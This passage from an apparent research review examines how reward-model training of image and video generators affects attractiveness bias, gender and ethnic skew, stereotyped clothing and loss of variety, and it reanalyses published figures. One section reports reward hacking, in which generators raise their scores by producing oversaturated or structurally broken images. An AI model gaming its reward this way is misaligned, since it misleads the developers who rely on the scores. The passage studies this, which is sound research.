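Tests of reward models control the pictures more closely. Mannering and colleagues took 100 photographs of faces and edited 40 attributes separately, each at four strengths, to produce 16,000 pictures. All had the caption "a photo of a face". For four of the five reward models trained on human preferences, the attractiveness edit correlated with the score at least as strongly as any other edit. The correlation was 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. It was 0.30 for ImageReward, whose instructions to raters put less weight on personal taste.

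Several of the reward models started from CLIP, but attractiveness wasn't among CLIP's five strongest correlations, so their preference for attractive faces probably came from the human choices they were later trained on. Editing errors cannot be the whole explanation, because HPSv3's scores also correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 in each of two sets of real photographs.

The effect is usually smaller when the prompt describes the face in more detail. Across pictures from five generators, the correlations for the four most affected reward models ranged from 0.07 to 0.35. Mannering and colleagues reduced them to 0.11 or less by adjusting each score according to the face's predicted attractiveness. This adjustment works for an attribute that a developer can name and measure. Someone would first have to notice a preference for traditional dress, then correct for it separately.

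In a stronger test of this preference, Mannering and colleagues used the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted the starting noise of three generators to raise the HPSv2.1 score. For one of them, PixArt-α, the faces' average predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, so HPSv2.1 was giving higher scores to faces that contradicted the prompt.

### When the user asks for an ugly picture

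Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is a general problem with training models towards one standard of beauty. Artists may ask for harsh colours, blur or an expression of grief, and a scorer that penalises these qualities will penalise a picture for following the request. The researchers also worry that users will gradually adapt their taste to what the models produce, which they call "reversed alignment".

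For their main test, they had a language model add requests to 300 ordinary captions for qualities that raters usually mark down, such as poor lighting or a chaotic composition. Ten generators made pictures from both the original and the altered prompts. Each scorer then received an altered prompt with both pictures and had to choose the picture that followed the prompt. A large vision-language model supplied the correct answers, and its judgements agreed closely with human ones. The table shows these results beside the correlations from the study of faces.

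| Scorer | Correlation with the attractiveness edit | Chooses the picture that follows the altered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.27 or weaker | 91% |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 85% |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 76% |
| MPS | 0.49 | 71% |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 57% |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 38% |

HPSv3 did worse than chance, and a test with faces gave a similar result. Guo and colleagues edited happy faces to look angry, afraid or sad, then asked for the negative emotion. HPSv3 chose the right face for anger only 19% of the time, while BLIP, an image–text model with no preference training, was right 96% of the time. It was clearly visible in most of the pictures, so HPSv3 must have given the emotion too little weight.

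Guo and colleagues also collected 2,928 real photographs with deliberate effects such as blur or film grain. They paired each with a clean generated picture of the same content and scored both against a prompt that requested the effect. HPSv3 gave the clean picture 5.9 more points on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. This may be partly due to how its makers selected the training data. Annotators had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time, and the makers kept only pairs with more than 95% confidence among annotators. This filtering reduces noise but also discards pairs on which people's tastes differ.

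One defence of these scorers is that most people prefer clear, attractive pictures, so developers are right to make them the default. Guo and colleagues accept that a general preference can guide the default, but object when it overrides an explicit request. They also note that Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image can produce both conventionally beautiful and deliberately ugly pictures, so users don't have to give up one to get the other.

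PickScore was trained on people's personal preferences and strongly favours attractive faces, yet in their own results it chose the requested ugly picture 85% of the time, as often as GPT-5 did. So training on human preferences doesn't by itself make a scorer ignore the prompt. The problem is worst in scorers that give general appeal too much weight, and a developer could address it by scoring appeal and prompt match separately. CLIP still did better than PickScore, so preference training may have made PickScore somewhat less accurate.

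Separate scores would help a user who asks for an angry face and gets a smiling one, because the smile contradicts the prompt. They would help less when a user asks for an Egyptian person and gets one in a robe, because the prompt doesn't rule out a robe and the prompt-match score may itself be higher when the person wears one.

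## What training on reward scores does to image models

Reward training changes the generator's weights, so what the scorer rates highly affects every later picture, even if the user turns guidance off. A developer can instead use the scorer only to pick the best of several pictures, which leaves the generator unchanged.

### One round of training

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that much of the later work builds on. In each round, the model generates a group of images for one prompt. For a given prompt, the starting noise normally determines the image, so the method adds fresh noise at every sampling step, in a way that in theory leaves the overall distribution of images unchanged. This noise lets the model try alternatives during training and makes it practical to calculate how likely the model was to take each step. The method also uses 10 sampling steps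 during training instead of 40, which produces rougher images but makes training more than four times as fast.

A scorer rates each finished image, and the program turns the scores R into relative advantages:

A_i = (R_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

The update then makes the denoising steps behind images with above-average scores more likely and those behind images with below-average scores less likely. A cap limits the effect of any one update, and a penalty of strength β discourages the model from moving away from the base model. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a generic version of this loop.

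Suppose four images score 21, 21, 21 and 23. Their advantages are −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73. If the last image had scored 21.02, the advantages would be the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. A small increase in score for traditional dress could therefore influence training as much as a large one, unless the images also differ in ways that affect the score more.

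### Why a matching score can act like guidance

The model that best balances reward against the penalty multiplies the base model's probability for each image by exp(r(x)/β), where r(x) is the image's reward and β is the weight of the penalty. The same formula applies when developers tune language models on human ratings. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) states the result for diffusion models, and *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (Lu, 2026) gives a short proof.

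Now let the reward be the log-probability that an image matches its prompt, r(x) = log p(c|x). Then exp(r(x)/β) is p(c|x) to the power 1/β. By Bayes' rule, p(c|x) is proportional to p(x|c)/p(x), so the optimum is

q*(x) ∝ p(x|c) × [p(x|c)/p(x)]^(1/β)

This is both the target of guidance with w = 1 + 1/β and the contrast rule with θ = 1/β. At β = 0.5, training would raise the share of traditional dress in the invented country from 10% to 93%. The exaggeration would then be in the weights, so setting the guidance scale to 1 would not remove it.

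Other researchers have used the link between reward fine-tuning and guidance. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) describes fine-tuning a model to do what classifier guidance does during sampling. In *Learn to Guide Your Diffusion Model* (2025), Galashov, Pokle and colleagues left the generator unchanged and learned guidance weights that raised the CLIP score of its images, which improved the match between images and prompts.

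Developers often keep guidance on after reward training, which strengthens the push toward typical features. If the model was trained without guidance and its unprompted predictions did not change, the two scales multiply. For example, a model trained at β = 1 and sampled at w = 3 would have the same target as the base model at w = 6. If guidance was on during training, its scale and 1/β add, so the same settings give w = 4.

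At the same nominal strength, though, reward training should exaggerate less than guidance. Training scores finished images, while guidance strengthens the push at every noise level, and Lu shows that the two procedures agree in general only when there is no extra push. In the ornate clothes example, an ideally trained model with β = 0.5 would reach the target for w = 3, while the deterministic sampler goes well past it.

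The derivation assumes that the scorer behaves like log p(c|x). A perfectly trained CLIP would, because for any one prompt its similarity differs from log p(c|x) only by a constant. Real scorers match this assumption less closely. VQAScore is a probability rather than its logarithm, and PickScore and HPS also reward good looks. CLIPScore's errors on ProtoBias suggest that it may favour common features over distinctive ones, in which case training on it would make traditional dress rarer. The scale of the score also matters, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Dividing scores by each group's standard deviation changes this scale from prompt to prompt. The derivation therefore shows that reward training can build in the overshoot of guidance, but not that it has done so in any particular model.

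In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on CLIP's score alone. This experiment comes closest to the case in the derivation. After 400 steps, the CLIP score had risen by 7.27%, but the HPS score, which predicts human preference, had fallen by 2.78%. Exaggerated features could have caused the fall, but so could ordinary damage to the pictures, and Ba and colleagues did not examine which features had changed.

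### How training removes variety

As β approaches zero, the optimum puts all its weight on the images with the highest reward. *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026) notes that maximising reward alone would also discard the information in the pretrained model.

Liu and colleagues saw something close to this when they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore without the penalty. The pictures converged on one style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical results. The quality scores did not reflect this problem, since all of them were higher than the original model's. With the penalty, the pictures stayed varied and PickScore rose from 21.72 to 23.31, almost as high as the 23.41 reached without it. The main drawback was longer training. Liu and colleagues showed the loss of variety only in example pictures and did not measure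 it.

*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measures "preference mode collapse", its term for convergence on a narrow range of high-scoring images. Its benchmark, DivGenBench, has 3,200 prompts about faces, art styles, layouts, and light and colour. A face prompt might specify an elderly South Asian woman with arched eyebrows. The face score is the average similarity between portraits, so a lower score means more variety. For the other three subjects, a higher score means more variety.

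Chen and colleagues' remedy, D²-Align, corrects the scorer. HPSv2.1 tends to give higher scores to smooth, glossy pictures, but Chen and colleagues noticed that it gave a glossy picture a lower score when they added the word "realistic" to the prompt. D²-Align replaces hand-picked words with a learned shift in the scorer's representation of the prompt. It first learns this shift over 3,000 steps while the generator stays fixed, then trains the generator on the corrected score. The table compares D²-Align with Flow-GRPO and with SRPO, another training method. GenEval measures how accurately a model draws the objects, colours and positions in a prompt.

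| FLUX.1 and its training | HPSv2.1 | GenEval | Face similarity | Style coverage | Layout variety | Light and colour variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0.310 | 0.663 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| Flow-GRPO on HPSv2.1 | 0.367 | 0.517 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| Flow-GRPO on HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |
| SRPO on HPSv2.1 | 0.296 | 0.623 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
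| D²-Align on HPSv2.1 | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

Training FLUX.1 with Flow-GRPO on HPSv2.1 scores raised the reward by 18% but cut style coverage by three quarters and more than halved the variety of light and colour. When 20 evaluators chose the model that best reflected the requested variety of light and colour, they picked the original FLUX.1 26.7% of the time and the Flow-GRPO version 7.7%.

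D²-Align scored better than the original model on all four measures of variety. It gave up some of the reward that Flow-GRPO gained, GenEval fell slightly, and the learned shift needs its own stage of training. The comparison also favours D²-Align, because it trained the generator for only 20 steps and Flow-GRPO for 300. SRPO also used 20 steps and kept most of the variety, so short training may explain part of the result. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because D²-Align was more varied on every measure than the Flow-GRPO run with both rewards, even though the two ended with the same HPSv2.1 score.

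Most of DivGenBench compares pictures from different prompts, so it does not measure narrowing in the strict sense. Only the layout score compares repeated pictures from one prompt. High face similarity can therefore mean that the model has stopped following requests for different ages or ethnicities, which is a serious but separate fault.

Exaggerating the features associated with each ethnicity could improve a generator's face score by making its portraits less alike across prompts. Adding CLIP to Flow-GRPO's reward lowered face similarity from 0.391 to 0.276, slightly below the original model's 0.280. CLIP rewards whatever distinguishes one prompt from another, so the improvement could reflect more accurate faces, more exaggerated ones or both.

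### Whether only the highest-scoring kind survives

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, argue that scoring each image separately makes collapse unavoidable. Suppose that a prompt can produce several kinds of image, where s_k is the share of kind k and r_k its average reward. They describe training with the equation

ds_k/dt = s_k × (r_k − average reward of all images)

Any kind of image that scores above average becomes more common. This raises the average, so kinds that were slightly above it drop below it and become rarer, and eventually only the kind with the highest reward remains. If traditional dress starts at 10% and scores 0.1 more than other clothes, its share passes 50% after 22 units of time and 99% after 68. With a smaller gap, traditional dress still takes over, but more slowly.

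The equation leaves out the penalty. With the penalty, training levels off when each kind's share equals its original share multiplied by exp(r_k/β), then rescaled so the shares add up to 1. At β = 0.1, traditional dress would stop at 23%. The argument therefore applies to training without a penalty. Liu, Huang and colleagues ran Flow-GRPO this way in their comparison because the penalty slowed the gain in quality too much.

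This kind of narrowing favours whatever the scorer rates highest, even if it is rare, unlike the simple rule used so far, squaring the shares, which favours what is already common. If a scorer rates robes highest, training on it can produce both narrowing and overshoot, with robes in nearly every picture. A variety score would fall in the same way if the scorer rated jeans highest.

*DiverseGRPO* proposes two changes. The first is to sort the images for each prompt into clusters of similar images and add a bonus to each image's reward, with larger bonuses for images in small clusters. The second is to replace the usual penalty, which is weakest in the first third of the denoising steps, with a constraint that is stronger in the first four steps and absent afterwards. Liu, Huang and colleagues made this change because they found that the first third of the steps accounts for about 66% of the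 variety among samples.

With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and PickScore, these changes raised the average perceptual distance between images from 0.128 to 0.152 and slightly raised the scores for quality and prompt match. The gains on FLUX.1, and with HPSv3 as the reward, were about 14%. The method requires extra clustering and two more settings to tune. Liu, Huang and colleagues give no distance for the untrained model, so it is unknown how much of the lost variety the method recovers. Their training curves show variety still declining, but more slowly than with Flow-GRPO.

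The bonus may also overshoot. An image in a cluster of n out of N images receives a bonus proportional to √(N/n). Suppose the clusters follow clothing and one picture in ten shows traditional dress, which is the correct share. Each of those pictures then receives three times the bonus of any other picture, which pushes the two kinds towards equal shares. If training had already put traditional dress in most pictures, the bonus would help, because it would favour ordinary clothes.

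### Reward hacking is a different fault

Reward hacking occurs when training raises the score but makes the result worse by the standard the score was meant to represent. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image model Janus-Pro separately on several rewards. Training on HPS produced vivid, oversaturated pictures. Rewards from an object detector and a prompt-match scorer led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects. Every reward led to structural errors, such as duplicated limbs, bent tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head.

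The scorers often failed to detect these errors. In 202 pairs of images, one clean and one with visible faults, HPS scored the clean image higher only 53% of the time. Hong and colleagues then built a scorer for such faults, ArtifactReward, by using about 200 example images to refine the instructions for a vision-language model. It was right for 80% of the pairs. Adding it to HPS training raised realism from 0.45 to 0.58 on a separate benchmark but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. Both scores rose when ArtifactReward was added to training with the object detector as the main reward, so its effect on the aesthetic score depends on which reward it is combined with.

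In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) report a more sudden failure. When they trained FLUX.1 on HPSv2, the score kept rising, but around step 160 the pictures became severely oversaturated. Training on another scorer, UnifiedReward, gradually made the pictures unnaturally dark. The researchers propose an "illusory advantage" as the explanation. Images in a group often have nearly equal scores, so dividing by the group's tiny standard deviation turns trivial differences into large advantages.

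One paper's remedy is to compare every pair of images in a group and use each image's win rate as its reward. This prevented the visible collapse and raised accuracy on the paper's own benchmark of detailed prompts from 61.3% to 69.5%, compared with 63.6% for training on UnifiedReward scores. Scoring time per training step rose from 3 to 7 seconds for groups of eight and from 5 to 22 seconds for groups of 16.

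In a control experiment, Wang, Li and colleagues kept UnifiedReward as the judge but converted its scores into win rates. This removed much of the drift towards darkness but raised accuracy only to 64.3%. Win rates therefore seem to make training more stable, while most of the gain in accuracy comes from the model that compares pairs.

Amplified small differences can't be the whole explanation, because win rates amplify them too. Scores of 21.00, 21.01, 21.02 and 21.03 become win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and these give the same advantages as the raw scores. The two methods differ when one image scores far above the rest. In a group of eight, that image's advantage can reach 2.65 with raw scores, but only 1.53 with win rates if there are no ties. Win rates may work mainly by limiting the influence of images with extreme scores. They would not remove a small but consistent preference for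 robes, since a picture with a robe would still win every comparison with an otherwise equal picture without one.

Oversaturated colours and extra limbs differ from exaggerated content because they don't mark a nationality or a job. A sharp, well-lit picture of a soccer player in a robe has no structural fault for ArtifactReward to penalise, so developers could eliminate the visible signs of reward hacking and still get the costumes. Training on an object detector produced simple scenes, which are closer to overshoot because they make the requested object easier to recognise, but Hong and colleagues did not compare the generated objects with real ones.

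Ba and colleagues also propose a remedy for reward hacking. Their method sets a separate target for each prompt, based on images that no other candidate beats on every score, and uses a vision-language model to remove scorers that start to fail. People preferred its images in nearly 80% of comparisons, but it requires several scorers, and one version also requires generating a set of images for every prompt before training. Images that improve on several scores could still share a stereotype that all the scorers reward.

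### No comparison with real people or objects

None of these six training studies measures exaggerated content against real images. Only *DiverseGRPO* and the study by Chen and colleagues report numerical measures of variety, and the other four concentrate on quality and prompt match. Chen and colleagues' style score estimates how much of a collection of real paintings the generated pictures cover. But an exaggerated Rococo picture could still be closest to a real Rococo painting, so it would count as coverage.

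Researchers could test for exaggeration with the Flow-GRPO code that Liu and colleagues have released. They would train one copy of a generator on CLIP's score and another on PickScore, saving versions along the way. Each version would generate images of people from many countries in everyday scenes, from the same starting noise and without guidance, and raters would label the clothes without knowing which version made each image. Traditional dress should become more frequent as training continues if CLIP rewards distinctive features, and rarer if it rewards common ones. Comparing the images with photographs of people doing the same things in those countries would show whether training had made the images more or less like real life.

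## What preference tuning does to video models

*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), a study of video generators, is the most complete before-and-after test of who appears in generated pictures. It tracks gender and ethnicity from human ratings of images to the reward models trained on those ratings, and then to video generators before and after training on the reward models' scores. Its test, VideoBiasEval, measures who appears in the videos but not whether anyone looks exaggerated.

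The prompts describe 42 actions, such as baking, fishing and reading, each in a fixed setting. They refer either to just "a person" or to someone from one of seven ethnic groups, and they don't mention gender. Each model made ten videos per prompt, and three vision-language models labelled the person's gender and ethnicity in 16 frames of each video. Majority votes decided the final labels. When three people checked 400 videos, the automatic labels correlated with theirs at 0.89 for gender and 0.73 for ethnicity, so the gender results are more reliable.

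The gender score, calculated from the prompts that name an ethnic group, is

(men − women) / (men + women)

A score of 0 means an even split, and 0.8 means 90% of the people are men. Cai and colleagues use the even split as a reference point, not an estimate of real life. A high score therefore means the model shows mostly men by default, which may or may not exaggerate their real share.

### Preferences in the ratings and the reward models

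The reward model HPSv2.0 was trained on ratings from HPDv2, and PickScore on ratings from Pick-a-Pic. Cai and colleagues looked at pairs in which one picture showed a man and the other a woman. Raters favoured men for 18 of 26 actions in HPDv2 and women for 11 of 18 in Pick-a-Pic. If each action were equally likely to favour men or women, splits at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time for HPDv2 and 48% for Pick-a-Pic, so the evidence for a preference is modest in HPDv2 and very weak in Pick-a-Pic.

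Cai and colleagues also report a strong preference for White people, who make up 43% of the people in HPDv2 and 40% in Pick-a-Pic. These shares don't show a preference, because White people may have been just as common in the pictures that raters rejected.

To test the reward models, Cai and colleagues used FLUX to generate 100 pictures for each combination of action, ethnicity and gender, then had the models score them against prompts that didn't mention gender. HPSv2.0 scored men an average of 0.60 standard deviations higher than women. HPSv2.1 and PickScore slightly favoured women, but no more clearly than CLIP, the network all three started from. The ethnic mix of the ratings did not lead any of the three to clearly favour White people, and HPSv2.0 gave them the lowest scores of the seven groups.

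### Two published pairs of video models

Cai and colleagues first compared models that other researchers had released. InstructVideo is a version of ModelScope tuned on HPSv2.0. T2V-Turbo is based on VideoCrafter2 and tuned on HPSv2.1 plus two scorers that compare videos with text.

| | Gender score before | Gender score after | Ethnic diversity before | Ethnic diversity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
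| ModelScope → InstructVideo | 0.481 | 0.529 | 0.054 | 0.027 |
| VideoCrafter2 → T2V-Turbo | 0.758 | 0.831 | 0.125 | 0.112 |

The gender score rose by 0.048 in the first pair, which could be due to chance (p = 0.11), and by 0.073 in the second, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009). The second increase means that the share of men in T2V-Turbo's videos rose from 88% to 92%. But its developers also distilled the model, training it to generate videos in fewer steps. A version distilled without a reward scored 0.803, so distillation may account for more than half of the increase.

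The diversity figure is the chance that two random videos of the same action show people of different ethnic groups when the prompt mentions only "a person". This figure, the study's closest measure of narrowing, fell in both pairs, but neither drop is statistically significant (p = 0.17 and 0.49).

Most of the skew existed before tuning. Cai and colleagues found slightly more women than men in WebVid-10M, a video dataset used to train the base models, and concluded that the male default probably came from the image models the video models were built on. However, if the gender labels for WebVid-10M came from captions, this comparison may use the wrong baseline, as Seshadri and colleagues found with images. The male default may also come from the text encoder, since *FAIRT2V* (2026) measured gender leanings for 16 occupations in CLIP's text encoder alone.

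### A moving baseline in the ethnicity scores

Cai and colleagues also report how far each ethnic group's share of the videos departs from an even split among seven groups (1/7, or 0.143). But several published scores are impossible on this definition. For example, the score for Black people in ModelScope's videos is −0.195, which would make their share negative.

The scores do add up to zero, as they should, if the baseline is one divided by the number of groups that appeared in each model's videos. The last column below gives the shares recalculated on that assumption. Each share corresponds to a whole number of videos out of 420 (42 prompts with ten videos each), which supports the assumption.

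| Model | Published White score | Groups that appeared | Recalculated White share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | 0.769 | 5 | 96.9% |
| InstructVideo | 0.783 | 5 | 98.3% |
| VideoCrafter2 | 0.690 | 5 | 89.0% |
| T2V-Turbo | 0.638 | 4 | 88.8% |
| VideoCrafter2, distilled without reward | 0.640 | 4 | 89.0% |
| the same, tuned on HPSv2.0 | 0.367 | 2 | 86.7% |
| the same, tuned on HPSv2.1 | 0.429 | 2 | 92.9% |
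| the same, tuned on PickScore | 0.683 | 5 | 88.3% |

Cai and colleagues report that T2V-Turbo reduced White dominance, and their statistical analysis gives a highly significant fall of 0.131. But in the recalculated figures, the number of videos showing White people barely changed, from 374 to 373. The reported reduction is an artefact of the changing baseline, which, judging by their scores, rose from 1/5 to 1/3, a difference of 0.133. They also describe HPSv2.1 as improving the balance for White people, but the recalculated White share rose from 89% to 93%.

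The apparent halving of diversity in InstructVideo is also based on few videos. People who were not White appeared in 13 of ModelScope's videos and seven of InstructVideo's. The one clearer sign of narrowing is that Black and East Asian people appeared in about 12 of the distilled model's videos before reward training, and in none after tuning on either version of HPS.

### Tuning one model on different rewards

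A better test of the reward's effect is to start from the same distilled model and change only the reward. Cai and colleagues did this with three existing reward models and two they trained for the purpose.

The study trained its own reward models on deliberately one-sided data. It used 2.94 million pairs of pictures showing the same action and ethnic group, one with a man and one with a woman. In one copy of the data, the picture of the man was always labeled as preferred, and in the other, the picture of the woman was. The study also added about 538,000 pairs of pictures without faces from HPDv2.

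| Reward used to tune the distilled model | Reward's average gap, men minus women | Men in the videos |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Trained to favour men | +1.53 | 98% |
| Trained to favour women | −0.74 | 65% |

The last two rows are the study's strongest causal evidence. The two reward models were trained on the same pictures with opposite labels, so the labels must have caused the difference between 98% and 65% men. A preference in rating data can therefore pass through a reward model and change who appears in videos. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) supports the link between reward models and output, reporting that optimising output with reward models changed the mix of people shown.

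Real ratings are much less one-sided, and the size of a reward model's gender gap does not predict the size of its effect. HPSv2.1 has only a slight gap in favour of women, about the same as CLIP's, but it reduced the share of men more than the reward model built to favour women did. Something else about HPSv2.1 must have contributed, possibly its strong preference for attractive faces, which Mannering and colleagues documented, if the generator could produce such faces more easily by drawing women. Tuning the same generator on CLIP's score would show whether a slight gender gap alone could cause this effect.

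T2V-Turbo was also trained with HPSv2.1, but its videos became slightly more male. Its two other scorers may have outweighed HPSv2.1. One reward model's gender gap is therefore not enough to predict how a system trained on several rewards will behave.

Cai and colleagues chose not to train a neutral reward model because they expected it to reinforce the existing male skew. In theory, it should preserve the skew, since equal rewards for men and women leave their shares unchanged. The same experiment could test for overshoot with pairs that show the same person in traditional and ordinary clothes.

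### How steadily a person keeps the same appearance

People in generated videos sometimes change appearance from one frame to the next. To measure this, Cai and colleagues calculated the share of frames whose label matches the video's majority label. If the judges label 12 of 16 frames Indian and the other four Latino, the score is 0.75.

| Distilled model | Average score, ethnicity | Same ethnicity in every frame | Average score, gender | Same gender in every frame |
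|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0.890 | 56.7% | 0.976 | 88.5% |
| Tuned on HPSv2.0 | 0.931 | 70.5% | 0.997 | 98.3% |
| Tuned on HPSv2.1 | 0.963 | 83.3% | 0.990 | 94.4% |
| Tuned on PickScore | 0.941 | 75.6% | 0.988 | 94.1% |

Steadiness increased with every reward, including the two that made the videos less male. Cai and colleagues argue that tuning entrenches bias by making it smoother and harder to notice. But real people don't change ethnicity in the middle of a video, so the increase is mainly an improvement in quality, although it could make a skewed set of videos look more convincing. The Markup's *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos* (2026) still found inconsistent movement or appearance in 11 of 36 clips from newer generators (Sora 2, Veo 3.1, Kling 2.5 and Hailuo 2.3).

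Tuned videos could also score as steadier because they contain less movement, which would make faces easier to label. In *DenseDPO*, Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) found that annotators comparing two independently generated videos often chose a nearly still one because the one with more movement had distorted limbs or flicker. Training on these choices substantially reduced movement.

Wu and colleagues addressed this by making both videos in each pair from the same real clip, adding noise and then removing it, so that the two had similar movement. Annotators also judged short segments separately, and in over 60% of pairs each video won at least one segment. This method kept the movement and did as well as ordinary preference tuning on quality and on following the prompt, with a third of the labelled data.

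Viewers do not seem to prefer stillness for its own sake. In *Frozen by the Mean* (2026), ten people compared 40 pairs of videos from three newer models. One video in each pair was made with guidance designed to increase movement, and people chose it 67% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. Raters may therefore object to visual faults rather than movement, but a generator trained on their choices still learns to avoid movement if it usually occurs with those faults. Preference tuning could likewise make costumes more common if the pictures that contain them happened to be sharper or better composed.

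### Evidence on current video generators

The models in VideoBiasEval date from 2023 and 2024, and its main experiment used reward models that score individual frames. *Video Generation Models* (2026) describes newer training methods that reward qualities of the whole video, such as consistency over time. Their effects on variety differ. *CoRe* (2026) reports that Wan 2.1 collapsed when trained on a fixed reward, but not when the reward model was updated during training. *TAGRPO* (2026) reports that a reward-trained version of Wan 2.2 produced more varied videos than its base model, and attributes this to reusing samples from earlier in training. However, that version animates a picture the user supplies, which largely determines who appears.

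Outsiders can usually test only the finished version of a commercial generator, so most of the evidence concerns default outputs, not the effect of tuning. Google's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) reports a skew towards lighter skin when the prompt doesn't specify race. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), which covers a newer video model, gives no demographic results.

Kapwing's *AI Diversity Report* is one of the few studies with a real-world baseline. Kapwing, whose video editor includes several of these generators, asked Veo 3, Sora 2, Kling and Hailuo for videos of up to 25 people with the same job. Women made up 21.6% of the lawyers, compared with 41.2% of real American lawyers. But the generators don't consistently exaggerate real differences. Most American teachers are women, yet Hailuo's share of women among teachers was 61 percentage points below the real share. The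 figures are also less precise than they look, because people in the same video are not independent samples.

Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026), in *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, made 30 videos for each of 17 occupations and compared their embeddings with those of videos of men and women. The strength of Sora's association between an occupation and men correlated at 0.93 with men's real share of that occupation. The occupations therefore fall in nearly the same order as in real life, but a correlation, like the straight-line fit by Girrbach and colleagues, doesn't show whether the differences between them are the right size. An instruction to avoid bias strengthened associations with Black people even for janitors and postal workers, two occupations Sora already associated with Black people.

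The closest evidence on exaggerated content is a small case study in *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2026), which used 24 videos made with Sora 2 Pro and Veo 3.1. A truck driver who failed at a task wore a rumpled checked shirt and a baseball cap, and Veo 3.1 added canned laughter. In another scene, the videos often went against the stereotype by showing a nurse as more dependent than a blind person, but the blind person still had sunglasses and a white cane. A count of who plays which role would not include these details.

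In the same study, comics showed stereotyped roles more often than photographs did, but they were also less often neutral. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Image with English prompts, stereotyped results rose from 17% of photographs to 45% of comics, while results against the stereotype rose from 10% to 36%. The stereotyped share of non-neutral results therefore fell from 63% to 55%. So the higher rate of stereotyped roles in comics may not mean that video, which also tells a story, will be more stereotyped than still pictures.

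Other recent studies measure cultural accuracy. In Rani, Dai and colleagues' *CultureScore* (2026), Wan 2.2 represented cultural details best of three models but had the lowest rating from VideoScore, an automatic scorer trained on human preferences. If this pattern were general, tuning on such a score could make videos less accurate. But when people judged seven models for Han, Su and colleagues' *CultureVidBench* (2026), the three proprietary models ranked highest on both visual quality and cultural accuracy. One of them, Veo 3.1 Fast, had the lowest accuracy in *CultureScore*. Neither study measures exaggeration. For example, one sample question in *CultureScore* is whether someone is wearing a traditional kimono with wide, square-cut sleeves, and a kimono far more ornate than real ones could still pass.

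## Whether overshoot shows what models take users to want

A human illustrator asked for "an Egyptian person" might draw a robe to make the country recognisable. A generator may draw the same robe because of what it has learned about what users want, because its scorer rewarded such features, or only because of its captions and sampling method. In the first case, a plainer request should be enough to change the picture. In the others, developers have to change the scorer, the captions or the guidance scale.

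### Three explanations

The communication explanation is that the model has learned that people want recognisable pictures. It draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in the 1970s that people interpret one another by assuming that speakers cooperate, saying what is relevant and as much as is needed. Someone who types "an Egyptian person" instead of "a person" presumably had a reason to mention Egypt and probably wants it to show. A model could learn this from captions, because caption writers also tend to mention what matters in a picture.

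Cognitive scientists have put Grice's idea into mathematics in what they call rational speech act models. These describe a speaker who chooses words by predicting what a literal-minded listener would make of them. For image generation, the picture x takes the place of the words, and the listener is a viewer who guesses the category c with probability L(c|x). In a simple version, the speaker chooses pictures in proportion to

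L(c|x)^α × exp(−cost(x))

where α measures how hard the speaker tries to be understood. Suppose a picture costs more the rarer it is for its category, so that exp(−cost(x)) equals p(x|c). By Bayes' rule, L(c|x) is proportional to p(x|c)/p(x), which gives

p(x|c) × [p(x|c)/p(x)]^α

This is the target of guidance with w = 1 + α. In the invented country, a cooperative illustrator with α = 1 would therefore draw traditional dress 55% of the time, so counting robes in pictures from neutral prompts can't show whether a model has learned anything about communication.

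People seem to want a good example when they name a category. In *Gibbs Sampling with People* (Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues, 2020), participants moved sliders until a colour best matched a word such as "lavender". In one version, the researchers averaged ten people's settings at each step, and other participants rated the resulting colours as better matches than those from single settings. In their theory, people choose an option with probability proportional to exp(γℓ), where ℓ is how well the option meets the request. A higher γ means less noisy choices, and averaging works like raising γ.

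The theory doesn't specify what makes a good example. If ℓ is log p(x|c), people favour what is common. With γ = 1 and one picture of each kind to choose from, they would pick traditional dress 10% of the time. If ℓ is instead the logarithm of the chance that a viewer guesses the country, the earlier figures of 91% and 48% for the two kinds of clothing imply that they would pick it about 66% of the time. Harrison and colleagues also used their method to explore the pictures an image network could produce. Researchers could use it to learn whether people who are asked for "an Egyptian person" settle on ordinary clothes or a robe.

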